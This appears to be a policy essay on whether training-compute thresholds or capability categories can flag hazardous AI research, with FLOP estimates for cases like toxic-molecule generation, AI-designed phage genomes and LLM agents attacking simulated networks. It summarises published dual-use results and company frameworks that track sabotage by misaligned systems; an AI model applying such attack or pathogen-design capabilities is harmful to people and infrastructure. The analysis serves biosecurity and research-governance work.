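Three links connect compute to harm. More compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, along fairly regular curves known as scaling laws. Models with lower loss tend to perform better on real tasks, but this improvement is less smooth. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, whose early versions could barely do arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Finally, a more capable model is usually more dangerous, though this also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler accept that all three links are imperfect and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

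Hooker's central objection is that developers can improve a model without much more compute, by using cleaner data, better fine-tuning or a new architecture. Cohere supports this with cases of small models beating large ones, such as Llama 3 8B outperforming Falcon 180B. Llama has 8 billion parameters, less than a twentieth of Falcon's 180 billion, but the difference in training compute is only about fivefold because Llama's developer trained it on more data. Llama's training used about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's used 3.5 trillion, so 6ND gives roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. The example still supports Hooker's objection, but much less strongly than it would if the models' compute differed as much as their size.

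The stronger evidence is about change over time. The same law journal article cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP to produce would take about 6 × 10^23 FLOP three years later, and a threshold fixed at 10^25 would miss it.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) tested individual innovations and concluded that most of the algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023 came from improvements whose benefit grows with scale. The most important was the switch to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The paper also found that small models had progressed much more slowly than people had assumed. If these findings are right, models far below a threshold catch up more slowly than the nine-month figure implies.

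Models trained with somewhat less compute than the threshold may still perform about as well as leading models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its R1 model performed about as well on reasoning tasks as o1, then one of OpenAI's best. R1's base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold of 10^25. The reinforcement learning that followed would have had to use about twice that much compute for the total to reach the threshold.

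Heim and Koessler reply that the relationship between compute and risk will probably shift gradually, giving regulators time to adjust the threshold. They also distinguish general progress from evasion, since a developer who cuts compute while using the same methods gets a worse model. This is a fair point about evasion, but a reviewer who wants to know whether a model is dangerous has little reason to care which of the two kept it below the threshold.

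#### Compute spent after training

Heim and Koessler cited estimates that some improvements made after pre-training are worth 5 to 20 times the original training compute. They suggested setting thresholds about an order of magnitude lower to allow for this. But they doubted that such improvements would let a model skip several generations, and noted that some work better on large models.

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) showed in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* how little compute one such improvement can take. They fine-tuned an existing 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 problems with worked reasoning, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips. They then made the model continue reasoning when it would otherwise have stopped, which raised its score on a mathematics competition from 50% to 57% without any further training. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain was two more correct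 answers, and the experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size. A training-compute total would not include any of the extra reasoning, however much of it a user paid for.

#### Can people measure it, early and from outside?

Cohere points to technical uncertainties in calculating FLOP. Heim and Koessler agree that no standard method exists but think the details matter little, because the compute of the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year. Only a developer close to the threshold might need an exact figure. The European Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, so a developer could report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith for a model that had used slightly more than 10^25.

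A larger problem for research review is that the person who needs to know a model's training compute may not be able to find it. Developers know how long they trained their models and on what, but they often don't publish this, and a graduate student who uses a commercial model through a website cannot work it out. The Commission seems to expect this problem, since it has a fallback rule for people who modify a model whose training compute is unknown. A funder could avoid the problem by publishing a list of models above the threshold, so that the student would only have to look up a name.

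Anyone training a model from scratch can estimate its training compute early, because large runs need months of planning and a budget, and even a small academic project has to reserve time on chips. For the same reason, the EU's rules say that notification can come before training. An early estimate is less reliable if the developer keeps adding reinforcement learning later, so the Commission tells providers to track the total throughout the model's life.

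Outsiders could also plausibly verify compute use, which Cohere itself lists among the advantages of using compute. Cloud companies know how many chips a customer used and for how long, and can confirm this without seeing the model or its data. The check would be harder if a developer owned its chips or split the work among several cloud companies. It also wouldn't show what the compute was for, because a thousand chip-hours spent removing a model's safeguards look much like a thousand spent teaching it a new language.

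#### From regulating companies to reviewing research

Cohere warns that thresholds could direct scrutiny to the wrong models, and in 2024 it added that no existing model was likely to meet them. That was probably true of the 10^26 threshold at the time, but Heim and Koessler had already found one model whose developer reported passing 10^25, and several others that had probably done so. The two sides are closer on the risk of misdirected scrutiny than they appear. Both favor thresholds that change over time. Cohere also suggests alternative or complementary measures, while Heim and Koessler want capability tests to follow the compute threshold. They compare it to the EU's rule that online platforms with 45 million monthly users must assess their systemic risks, where reaching the user count triggers an assessment but doesn't imply that the platform is harmful.

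Compute holds up reasonably well against Hooker's objections as a first filter for regulating large AI companies. The argument for it applies poorly to research review, because Heim and Koessler count it as an advantage that compute tracks cost. On their rather optimistic assumptions about chip prices, training a model with 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one with 10^26 about $70 million, so a threshold at that level exempts start-ups and academic researchers. A trigger for research review has to cover academic researchers when their work is hazardous, and very few of them have $7 million to spend on a single training run.

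## How much compute hazardous machine learning papers use

A research group that cannot afford a $7 million training run can still train models. To see how much it can do, consider an accelerator, a chip designed for the arithmetic of machine learning. Suppose its peak speed is 10^15 operations per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, and that 40% of this goes into useful work, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. In a day, the chip delivers

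0.4 × 10^15 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP.

Eight of these chips, a common number for one server, perform about 2 × 10^21 FLOP in a week. That is about 1/5,000 of the EU's threshold of 10^25 and 1/50,000 of the 10^26 in the California and New York laws. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) puts the cost of 10^23 FLOP at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. At that rate, a week on eight chips should cost several thousand dollars, which many academic groups can afford.

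Much of the published work that worries specialists would fit into that week, and some of it into an hour.

### Narrow models need little compute

In 2022 Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins published a short comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that became a standard example of dual-use machine learning. Urbina and Ekins worked for a small US drug-discovery company, which a Swiss government laboratory had invited to speak at a conference on how new technology might affect the chemical and biological weapons treaties. For the talk, they set the company's molecule-designing model to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. According to the text reproduced by Ekins in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the model produced 40,000 molecules that met their scoring threshold in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX and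 other known chemical weapons.

The team gave no FLOP figure and mentioned only an in-house server. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* identifies the hardware as a 2015 Mac. If that computer performed 10^12 operations per second, which is a guess, six hours come to about 2 × 10^16 FLOP. A modern accelerator would do the same arithmetic in about a minute. The estimate leaves out any earlier training of the company's commercial model and could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, but even a total a hundred times higher would be millions of times below 10^25 FLOP.

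Nobody made the molecules, and the toxicity figures were predictions. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, told Scientific American that what seemed possible in theory had repeatedly failed in practice in past weapons programmes. Still, a reviewer would want to see a project like this before it ran. The authors wrote that the idea of misuse "had never previously struck us", so a trigger that depended on their own suspicions would probably have failed too.

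A model that only designs small molecules can be small and still work well, because it does not have to learn grammar, history or programming. The same is true of many biological models. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of EVEScape, which was built to predict which viral mutations escape human immunity. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the compute used for AI models, finds that specialised protein models such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, use about a tenth of the training compute of the largest protein language models.

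Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (2026) is based on a database of 1,196 models. Most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, and the reported training compute ranges from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI judges that the availability and quality of data limit these models more than compute does, and that compute might matter even less for abilities related to misuse. A direct test would compare hazard ratings with compute, but nobody seems to have published one. Some of the ratings exist. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* mentions an earlier study that put 13 of 57 leading biological tools in its "Red" category of high concern.

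Some biological models are much larger. ESM3, from the US company EvolutionaryScale, generates new proteins. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, Stanford and Nvidia, is trained on DNA and can write new sequences. The worry is that someone could use such a model to design a toxin or alter a virus. Thomas Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, report that the largest version of ESM3, with 98 billion parameters, took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, and BioAtlas' *Evo 2 entered the model lineage* gives its training data as 9.3 trillion base pairs. Each base counts as one token, so 6ND gives

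6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

Training Evo 2 on eight accelerators would take about 22 years, but its training compute is well below the EU threshold. Epoch AI reports that the largest biology-specific training runs still use about a hundred times less compute than those of the leading general models.

### A paper can borrow a trained model

In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) used AI to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They first released the work in September 2025. They made and tested nearly 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. The team chose bacteriophages partly because they do not infect people, according to Science News' *AI generated its first working genome*. Hanke and colleagues describe the concern that a similar approach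 might work for small viruses with pandemic potential.

The team fine-tuned versions of Evo 1 and Evo 2 with 7 billion parameters on about 15,000 genomes from one family of phages. At roughly 5,000 bases per genome, that is 7.5 × 10^7 tokens, and one pass through the data takes

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (7.5 × 10^7) ≈ 3 × 10^18 FLOP.

Ten passes for each of the two models would still take less than two days on one accelerator. The fine-tuned models could reproduce the genome the team used as a template, while the original models failed the same test.

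Most of the compute behind the result was therefore used before the project began. Evo 1 was trained on about 300 billion bases and the smaller Evo 2 model on a little over 2 trillion, which implies roughly 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP. The group had helped to build both models, so in this case the developers and users were largely the same people. But the models are published, so other groups can also build on them. Building on an existing model is common in the field. Developers fine-tuned 253 of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's database from an existing one, and 58 of those started from a single family of protein models, ESM-2.

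Research on AI agents that break into computers often involves no training. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands and see the results. In *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Autonomously Execute Multi-host Network Attacks* (2025), Brian Singer and colleagues tested commercial models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers. The models could not carry out the attacks with existing prompting methods. After the team added a software layer between the models and the network, the models reached at least some of their goals on nine of the ten networks.

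In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Justin Lin and colleagues (2025) compared several agents with ten human professionals on a real university network of about 8,000 machines rather than a simulation. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The best agent found nine valid vulnerabilities and came second overall.

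Both teams used models that companies had already trained, so their own training compute was zero. Running the agents took compute, but the legal thresholds do not count it. Suppose an agent processes a billion tokens using a model with 100 billion active parameters. At two operations per parameter for each token, this takes 2 × 10^20 FLOP, or about six days on one accelerator.

A funder could try to close this gap by counting the training compute of any model a paper uses toward the paper's own total. Both cyber papers would then probably qualify if the companies' models exceeded 10^25 FLOP, though their developers generally do not disclose training compute. A historian's paper that used the same model to transcribe letters would also qualify. The bacteriophage paper would still not qualify, because its total would be about 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold.

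### A training method matters most when others scale it up

A paper about a training method can have most of its effect in other laboratories. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), by Zhihong Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek, introduced a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers the same question many times and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. The method does not need a second large model to estimate how well the first should do.

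The experiment used a model with 7 billion parameters and about 144,000 mathematics questions, with 64 attempts at each question and at most 1,024 tokens per attempt. One pass through the questions therefore involves at most 9.4 billion tokens. At eight operations per parameter for each token, two to generate the answers and six to train on them, the total is about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. Even with the additional models that score and check the answers, the total stays below 10^21 FLOP, or about half a week on eight accelerators. The model's score on a standard test of competition mathematics rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

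DeepSeek later applied the same method to the much larger base model behind R1. In one experiment, reinforcement learning alone raised the model's score on a harder competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. Many other developers then adopted the method.

Neither project was hazardous in itself, and better mathematics is a benefit. But a method for teaching a model to find security flaws could spread in the same way, and its first paper might report an equally modest gain on an equally small model. A reviewer who knew exactly how much compute that experiment used would still know almost nothing about what the method could do on a model 30 times more expensive.

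### How far the papers fall below the thresholds

The table compares these cases with the lowest general threshold in force, the EU's 10^25 FLOP, and with the 10^23 FLOP that President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set for biological models. The comparison is only of size, since the EU threshold presumably exempts the protein and DNA models and the executive order is no longer in force.

| Work | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Compared with 10^25 | Compared with 10^23 for biology |
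|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic molecules (Urbina and colleagues) | 2 × 10^16 | Estimate: six hours at 10^12 per second | 500 million times below | Does not apply; the data are chemical |
| Bacteriophage genomes (King and colleagues) | 3 × 10^18 per model and pass | Estimate: 6ND, fine-tuning only | 3 million times below | 30,000 times below |
| Reinforcement learning method (Shao and colleagues) | Under 10^21 | Estimate: upper limit for one pass | Over 10,000 times below | Does not apply |
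| ESM3, largest version | 1.07 × 10^24 | Reported by its developers | 9 times below | 11 times above |
| Evo 2, largest version | 2.2 × 10^24 | Estimate: 6ND | 4 to 5 times below | 22 times above |
| Network attack agents (Singer and colleagues; Lin and colleagues) | None | The teams trained no model | No ratio | Does not apply |

These cases are well known, not randomly sampled, so they can't be used to estimate sensitivity. But errors in the compute estimates are far too small to explain the mismatch. Even if the bacteriophage team had made a hundred passes through its data instead of ten or fewer, its project would have used less than one ten-thousandth of the compute set by the EU threshold.

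Lowering the general threshold would not fix it. A threshold low enough to include one pass of the bacteriophage fine-tuning would also include any project that used a single accelerator for about two hours. Nearly every machine learning paper that trains a model would then need a review, including many student projects, and the cyber agents would still be exempt.

### The lower threshold for biology

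Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, tried to deal with part of the problem by setting a threshold for biology a thousand times lower than its general one. Companies had to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^23 operations using "primarily biological sequence data". Both thresholds were provisional, pending a definition from the Secretary of Commerce.

Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, published in 2024, covered nearly a hundred models and named one above the threshold, xTrimoPGLM-100B. This protein model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, which works out to 6 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute. Its developers ran 768 Nvidia A100 chips for a little over five months. The chips therefore averaged about 18% of their peak speed, so the 40% assumed for the eight accelerators may be too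 high. The developers were Tsinghua University and BioMap, a Chinese biotechnology company, so it is doubtful that a US reporting rule would have applied to the one model that clearly met its description.

More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Epoch AI estimated at the time that the compute used for such models had been growing eight- to tenfold a year, which suggested that the next generation would cross it. In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, Villalobos and Atanasov later described a rapid rise in compute from 2017 to 2021 followed by a slowdown. Epoch AI estimates recent growth at 3.7-fold a year for the largest protein language models and 2.2-fold for the largest specialised models, though both estimates have wide margins of error. At those rates, a tenfold increase would take about 21 months for the protein language models and nearly three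 years for the specialised models.

ESM3 is the clearest example of a model the order would have covered. A US company announced it in June 2024, while the order was in force, and training its largest version took 11 times the threshold amount of compute. Evo 2 exceeded the threshold by more, but it appeared in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. The order was also addressed to companies, and a non-profit institute led the work on Evo 2.

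The threshold would have covered fewer of the versions that people can download and modify. The open version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. Even if EvolutionaryScale had trained it on as much data as the largest version, about 1.8 trillion tokens, the training would have used 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Evo 1 is also well below the threshold, and the smaller Evo 2 model is close enough that whether it is covered could depend on how one counts compute. Researchers started from these two Evo models to design the bacteriophage genomes.

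The word "primarily" left another gap in the biological threshold. Galactica-120B, a language model for science, took more than 10^23 operations to train, and its data included large protein and gene databases. Epoch AI concluded that the threshold probably did not apply, because most of the data was text. The same could be true of a much larger model. A general model trained with 10^25 FLOP typically uses around 10 trillion tokens. The roughly 7 billion known protein sequences, at perhaps 300 amino acids each, would make up about 2 trillion of them. A developer could include every known protein and the training data would still be only one-fifth biological, while the compute would be well under the general threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

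Training compute is also harder to look up for biological models than for language models. Epoch AI had estimates for only 163 of the 361 biological models in an earlier version of its database, and in 2026 it had them for only a small subset. Biological models vary in design, so a single formula like 6ND often does not fit. A grants clerk would therefore have to rely on the applicant's own calculation, which many applicants have evidently never published.

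Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds for general models but are uncertain whether one makes sense for specialised biological tools. Their test is whether risk in a field rises reliably with compute. For these tools, research has not established the scaling laws that would show this, and data quality matters much more. They add that a threshold becomes impractical if too many people can reach it. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Halstead similarly expects such tools to need a different policy response from chatbots.

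Later proposals rely less on compute. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) suggests that regulation should begin with two groups: models trained on very large amounts of biological data with very large computational resources, for example more than 10^26 operations, and models trained with less compute on especially sensitive biological data. The first group would include nothing in the table and, on Epoch AI's figures, no biology-specific model so far, so regulation would depend almost entirely on the data condition. Hanke and colleagues propose reviewing biological models before they are trained, and do not use compute as a trigger. They would review a model if its developers can reasonably expect it to have a capability of concern, meaning a specific harmful ability, or plan to train it on sensitive data.

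### What the high thresholds are for

The people who designed compute thresholds did not intend them for screening papers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists sparing academic researchers as an advantage, so a threshold that excludes a doctoral student with eight accelerators is working as intended.

There is also good reason to treat general models differently, because their developers often cannot say in advance which dangerous abilities they will have. These abilities may appear without anyone aiming for them, so size is a useful warning. Heim and Koessler therefore consider models larger than any existing one the most important to include. Size adds little when the proposal already describes the model's purpose. EVEScape's developers, for example, knew what it was supposed to predict before they trained it and could have told a reviewer.

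The most capable general models are usually still among the largest. More efficient training methods let small models catch up with last year's leaders, but the companies with the most compute can use the same methods. Cyber research also depends on the most capable models. If a threshold makes a company test its model for hacking ability and restrict harmful uses, some of the benefit carries over to every agent built on it.

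The experiment by Singer and colleagues shows that that protection is incomplete. The models failed with existing prompting methods and did much better with the team's software. A company that had tested its model only with existing methods would have underestimated what the model could do after the paper came out.

Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and they expect other regulations to address some of these risks. Those regulations are largely missing for biological models. Hanke and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that neither universities nor companies faced legally binding requirements to reduce the misuse of such models. The US policy released the following month left purely computational research almost entirely unrestricted.

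## Capability categories: naming a field and naming an effect

The toxic-molecule project needed almost no compute, but a one-line description of it would have worried most reviewers. An obvious alternative to counting FLOP is to select projects by what their models could do. AI companies and legislators already sort risks this way, under short headings such as "bio" and "cyber". Such a heading can refer to any of four things:

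- A field is a subject of study. Biology is a field, and most of it, from pond ecology to crop breeding, has nothing to do with weapons.
- A capability category is a named area of possible harm. In biology this is usually biological uplift, the extra help that a model gives someone who wants to cause harm with a pathogen or toxin.
- A capability of concern is a specific harmful ability that someone could test, such as predicting which mutations let a virus escape immunity.
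- A threshold is the amount of that ability at which a duty begins.

OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry combines several of these. According to the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches that level if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. The threshold depends on three qualifications, without which a good textbook might also meet the definition. The help must be meaningful, it must work for people with only a basic technical background, and it is compared with the tools available in 2021.

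### Which of the four is the pathogen?

When an investigator writes a proposal, she knows whether she will use a listed pathogen, which is already dangerous, but she has to forecast whether her work will cause a change that counts as a listed outcome.

For a project that trains a new model, a capability of concern is therefore the counterpart of a listed outcome. Hanke and colleagues likewise compare the forecast they ask of model developers with the one the 2024 policy asked of laboratory researchers. They add the useful presumption that developers who set out to build a capability should expect to succeed. This presumption makes the forecast fairly easy for a model with one purpose, but helps much less with a foundation model, which developers train for many uses. Hanke and colleagues concede that the capabilities of concern are less apparent in such models.

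The counterpart of a field in the old policies is "life sciences", which marked only their outer boundary and did not by itself require committee review. A field resembles a listed pathogen more than a capability category does in one respect, which is that a clerk can usually tell whether a project is biology. But a committee can learn almost nothing about the hazard from the word "biology", whereas it could get some information from "anthrax". A capability category comes closer to describing the hazard, though it is only a heading for a group of outcomes.

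Neither of the old lists had thresholds. "Increases transmissibility" was listed without a minimum increase, and the committee decided at the end whether the threat was significant. A company that sets a capability threshold is trying to make that judgment in advance.

None of the four is an ingredient, then, if the project creates the ability. But a model that already has the ability is an ingredient for a project that builds on it. The teams that built network-attack agents started from commercial models that already had some skill at hacking, much as a virologist starts from a virus that is already virulent. A clerk could look up such a model by name if someone had tested it and published the result.

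### Categories in company policies and laws

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches them. The table compares three of these frameworks with two legal texts. The frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July; OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, from April of that year; and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version. OpenAI still named the same areas as in its 2025 framework in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model. The legal texts are the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under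 the AI Act, and California's SB 53. The entries for SB 53 come from its definition of catastrophic risk.

| Area of harm | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes, two thresholds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | No | Studied, not tracked | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack | No threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
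| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not as a separate risk | No |
| Persuasion or manipulation | No | Dropped in April 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loss of control | Yes, as sabotage by misaligned systems | Studied, not tracked | Yes, in exploratory form | Yes | Yes |

Only chemical and biological weapons appear in all five. Cyber appears in four, and automated AI research concerns the companies more than the legislators. The agreement is not fully independent, because company frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

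A developer can leave a category out of its framework and still consider the area harmful. Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risks and addresses other concerns elsewhere, for instance in its rules for users. OpenAI explains in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it tracks a capability if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. A capability must meet all five criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

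Whether persuasion counts as a main risk category depends on which OpenAI document is used. OpenAI stopped evaluating it specifically in April 2025, although its recent models had already risen to "medium" risk in that area, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Yet OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations in California and the EU, includes harmful manipulation among its main risk categories. A university that borrowed its categories from OpenAI would therefore review research on persuasive chatbots only if it used the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

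Texts that share a category can also set very different thresholds. For AI research, a model reaches OpenAI's High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to a 2024 baseline. Anthropic's threshold is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles and plausibly much of the increase is due to automation. A university committee could not apply either threshold to a paper, because both measure a finished model against the work of a company.

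For biology, the choice of threshold affects which research counts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an industry brief, distinguishes lowering the barriers to entry from raising the maximum harm. Anthropic's two thresholds reflect roughly the same distinction. The first concerns help for people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. The second concerns a well-funded team that could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred, to develop a new weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A difficult new method for designing viral proteins might matter for the second threshold but be useless to the people covered by the first.

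The wording also changes quickly. Anthropic (2026) lists an April revision that clarified its AI research threshold, because readers could take "doubling the rate of progress" to mean either faster gains in AI capabilities or more productive researchers. In May it revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. In February it had written that ruling out an earlier AI research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". An outside committee would have much less information than Anthropic, which has full access to its own models.

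### Capabilities of concern for biological models

*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) is much more specific. For each outcome listed in the 2024 US policy, it gives examples of what an AI model might do to bring that outcome about. The table shortens the examples for the nine outcomes in Category 1.

| Listed outcome | Matching capability of concern |
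|---|---|
| Increases transmissibility | Designing genetic or protein changes that help a pathogen spread and leave it viable |
| Increases virulence | Designing changes that make a pathogen more harmful, or a harmless organism harmful |
| Increases toxicity or produces a new toxin | Designing toxic molecules or proteins |
| Increases stability or ease of dissemination | Modelling or designing survival in the environment; forecasting an outbreak's spread from genetic data |
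| Alters host range or tropism | Designing changes that let an animal pathogen infect people, or widen its range |
| Makes the agent harder to detect | Designing sequences that keep their function but no longer resemble known ones |
| Increases resistance to treatments or preventives | Designing genomes or proteins that confer resistance |
| Disrupts existing immunity | Designing variants that escape immunity from vaccines or earlier infection |
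| Makes a host population more susceptible | Designing pathogens or toxins that affect particular groups of people |

For Category 2, which covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, they repeat three of these for human pathogens and add two kinds of practical help: guidance through the laboratory steps for making a pandemic pathogen, and help acquiring one, including by evading the screening of DNA orders. A general language model might offer either, so the list extends beyond specialised biological models.

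Pannu and colleagues kept the list of outcomes and dropped the list of agents. They cite an earlier judgement that pathogen lists are "both too specific and too ambiguous", and argue that lists of whole organisms are poorly suited to modern biotechnology, which increasingly borrows parts of organisms. They accept that lists set clear boundaries and remain useful for controlling access to the organisms. But under the 2024 policy, a project with any of the nine Category 1 outcomes fell into that category only if it also used a listed agent. That requirement kept a great deal of ordinary microbiology out of committee review, and using outcomes alone would make all of it subject to review.

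The list would need more work before anyone could use it as a trigger. The paper that proposed it calls the capabilities generic and says that somebody still has to turn them into standard tests. It recommended that developers run those tests on a finished model before releasing it, so the list was not originally a way to screen proposals. Hanke and colleagues, four of whom also wrote the earlier paper, later adapted it for that use. Testing is difficult even with a finished model. The only sure way to learn whether a designed virus works is to make it, which is why the US government asked for "peaceful proxy" tests with less accident risk.

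Of the abilities on the list, Pannu and colleagues considered only the design of viral variants that escape immunity to be fully realised and scientifically validated at the time. Most of the list was therefore a forecast. This is an advantage in a trigger, because a list limited to demonstrated abilities would always miss the first paper to demonstrate a new one.

Some entries are also broader than they look. The list includes forecasting an epidemic from a pathogen's genome, which health agencies want to do. Several entries are laboratory methods for producing data quickly, such as screening many variants for virulence. The data can be used to train a model, but the methods need not involve AI.

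### Carrying the seven effects over to language models

Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, had already taken the DURC idea further from biology. They rewrote for generative AI each of the seven kinds of experiment that a US advisory board identified in 2007. These became the seven effects of the 2012 policy.

Some of the translations are natural. "Enhances the harmful consequences" of an agent becomes the use of language models for persuasive disinformation, deepfakes and stronger cyberattacks. Disrupting immunity becomes outpacing watermarks, fact-checking software and other defences. Others are looser, such as treating an agent's host range as the range of people who can misuse a model, which widens when models are cheap, because a pathogen's hosts are its victims rather than the attackers.

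Grinbaum and Adomaitis consider the objection that the comparison fails because pathogens usually exist in nature and AI systems do not. They reply that the altered H5N1 viruses of 2011 did not exist in nature either, and biologists still treated that work as dual-use research of concern. This answers the objection. A more important difference is that the seven effects describe changes, while most of the rewritten versions describe language models as a class. Words such as "enhances", "increases" and "alters" compare an agent after the experiment with the same agent before it. The rewritten versions say, for instance, that language models are cheap to copy and that people increasingly depend on them. A paper on making a model slightly better at summarising contracts fits these descriptions about as well as a paper on automated phishing.

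The two authors accept this conclusion and propose that powerful generative AI research, including research on language models, should count as DURC. Used as a trigger for review, this category would cover most of a field. They seem to want the label for a different purpose, since they stress its "symbolic and political value" and say that it need not lead to bans or even to rigid regulation. Their first practical recommendations are standard tests for deliberate abuse and attempts by independent testers to provoke harmful behaviour, with the results published alongside the model.

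They also acknowledge difficulties. Earlier biosecurity guidance asked scientists to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible", which few researchers could put into practice. DURC rules also rely mainly on public funding, but private companies pay for most large language models.

A closer translation would keep the comparison and trigger review when a project makes a model measurably better at a named harmful task than it was before. The work by Singer and colleagues would qualify because their software layer made existing models much better at network attacks, but the paper on summarising contracts would not. Somebody would still need to name the harmful tasks, as Pannu and colleagues did for biology.

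### Four projects that divide careful reviewers

Definitions like these work well on the toxic-molecule project. The following invented cases are harder.

#### A protein-structure predictor

A team wants to train a model that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. This is plainly biology, but predicting a shape is not on the list of capabilities of concern, although it is a step towards some of them. For example, knowing the shape of a viral protein helps someone work out how to make it bind to human cells.

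One reviewer compares the predictor to a microscope and lets it through. Another recalls that the 2024 definition of DURC included results that someone could misuse with "only minor modification", and asks how much more work misuse would take. The two reviewers may agree about everything the model does and disagree only about how close to the harm an ability has to be to trigger review.

Evidence from another kind of model partly supports the second reviewer. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning Evo 2 on such viruses made it better at predicting which SARS-CoV-2 variants escape immunity. If a small step like this could do the same for a structure predictor, "minor modification" would be a fair description.

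The other condition that Hanke and colleagues set for a review is training on sensitive pathogen data. Under the classification that Bloomfield and colleagues propose, such data may include protein structures from viruses that infect animals or plants. Both reviewers could check whether a model was trained on such data, even if they still disagreed about microscopes.

#### A benchmark for finding software vulnerabilities

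A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Suppose a team collects 500 old security flaws in real programs and measures how many each model finds. This benchmark clearly belongs in the cyber category, but it has no abilities of its own.

A reviewer from a safety team might see a set of 500 automatically scored cyber tasks as a necessary test, since companies cannot apply a cyber threshold without one. A reviewer who trains models would notice that the same tasks could serve as training material, because reinforcement learning needs tasks with automatic scores. Pannu and colleagues lean towards the second view in biology, because they list methods of producing training data alongside the abilities themselves.

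The two reviewers might also disagree about whether finding a flaw is harmful, since defenders have to find flaws before they can fix them. OpenAI's High level for cyber refers to discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities, so a benchmark that stops at discovery doesn't fully match that description. The reviewers would probably disagree less if the proposal stated whether the tasks reward a working attack and whether the team will publish the answers.

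#### A general reasoning method

A paper like *DeepSeekMath* might present a cheaper way to train models to reason and test it only on mathematics problems. It would belong to no hazardous field and involve no capability of concern of its own, but its method might improve nearly every ability a model has, including the harmful ones.

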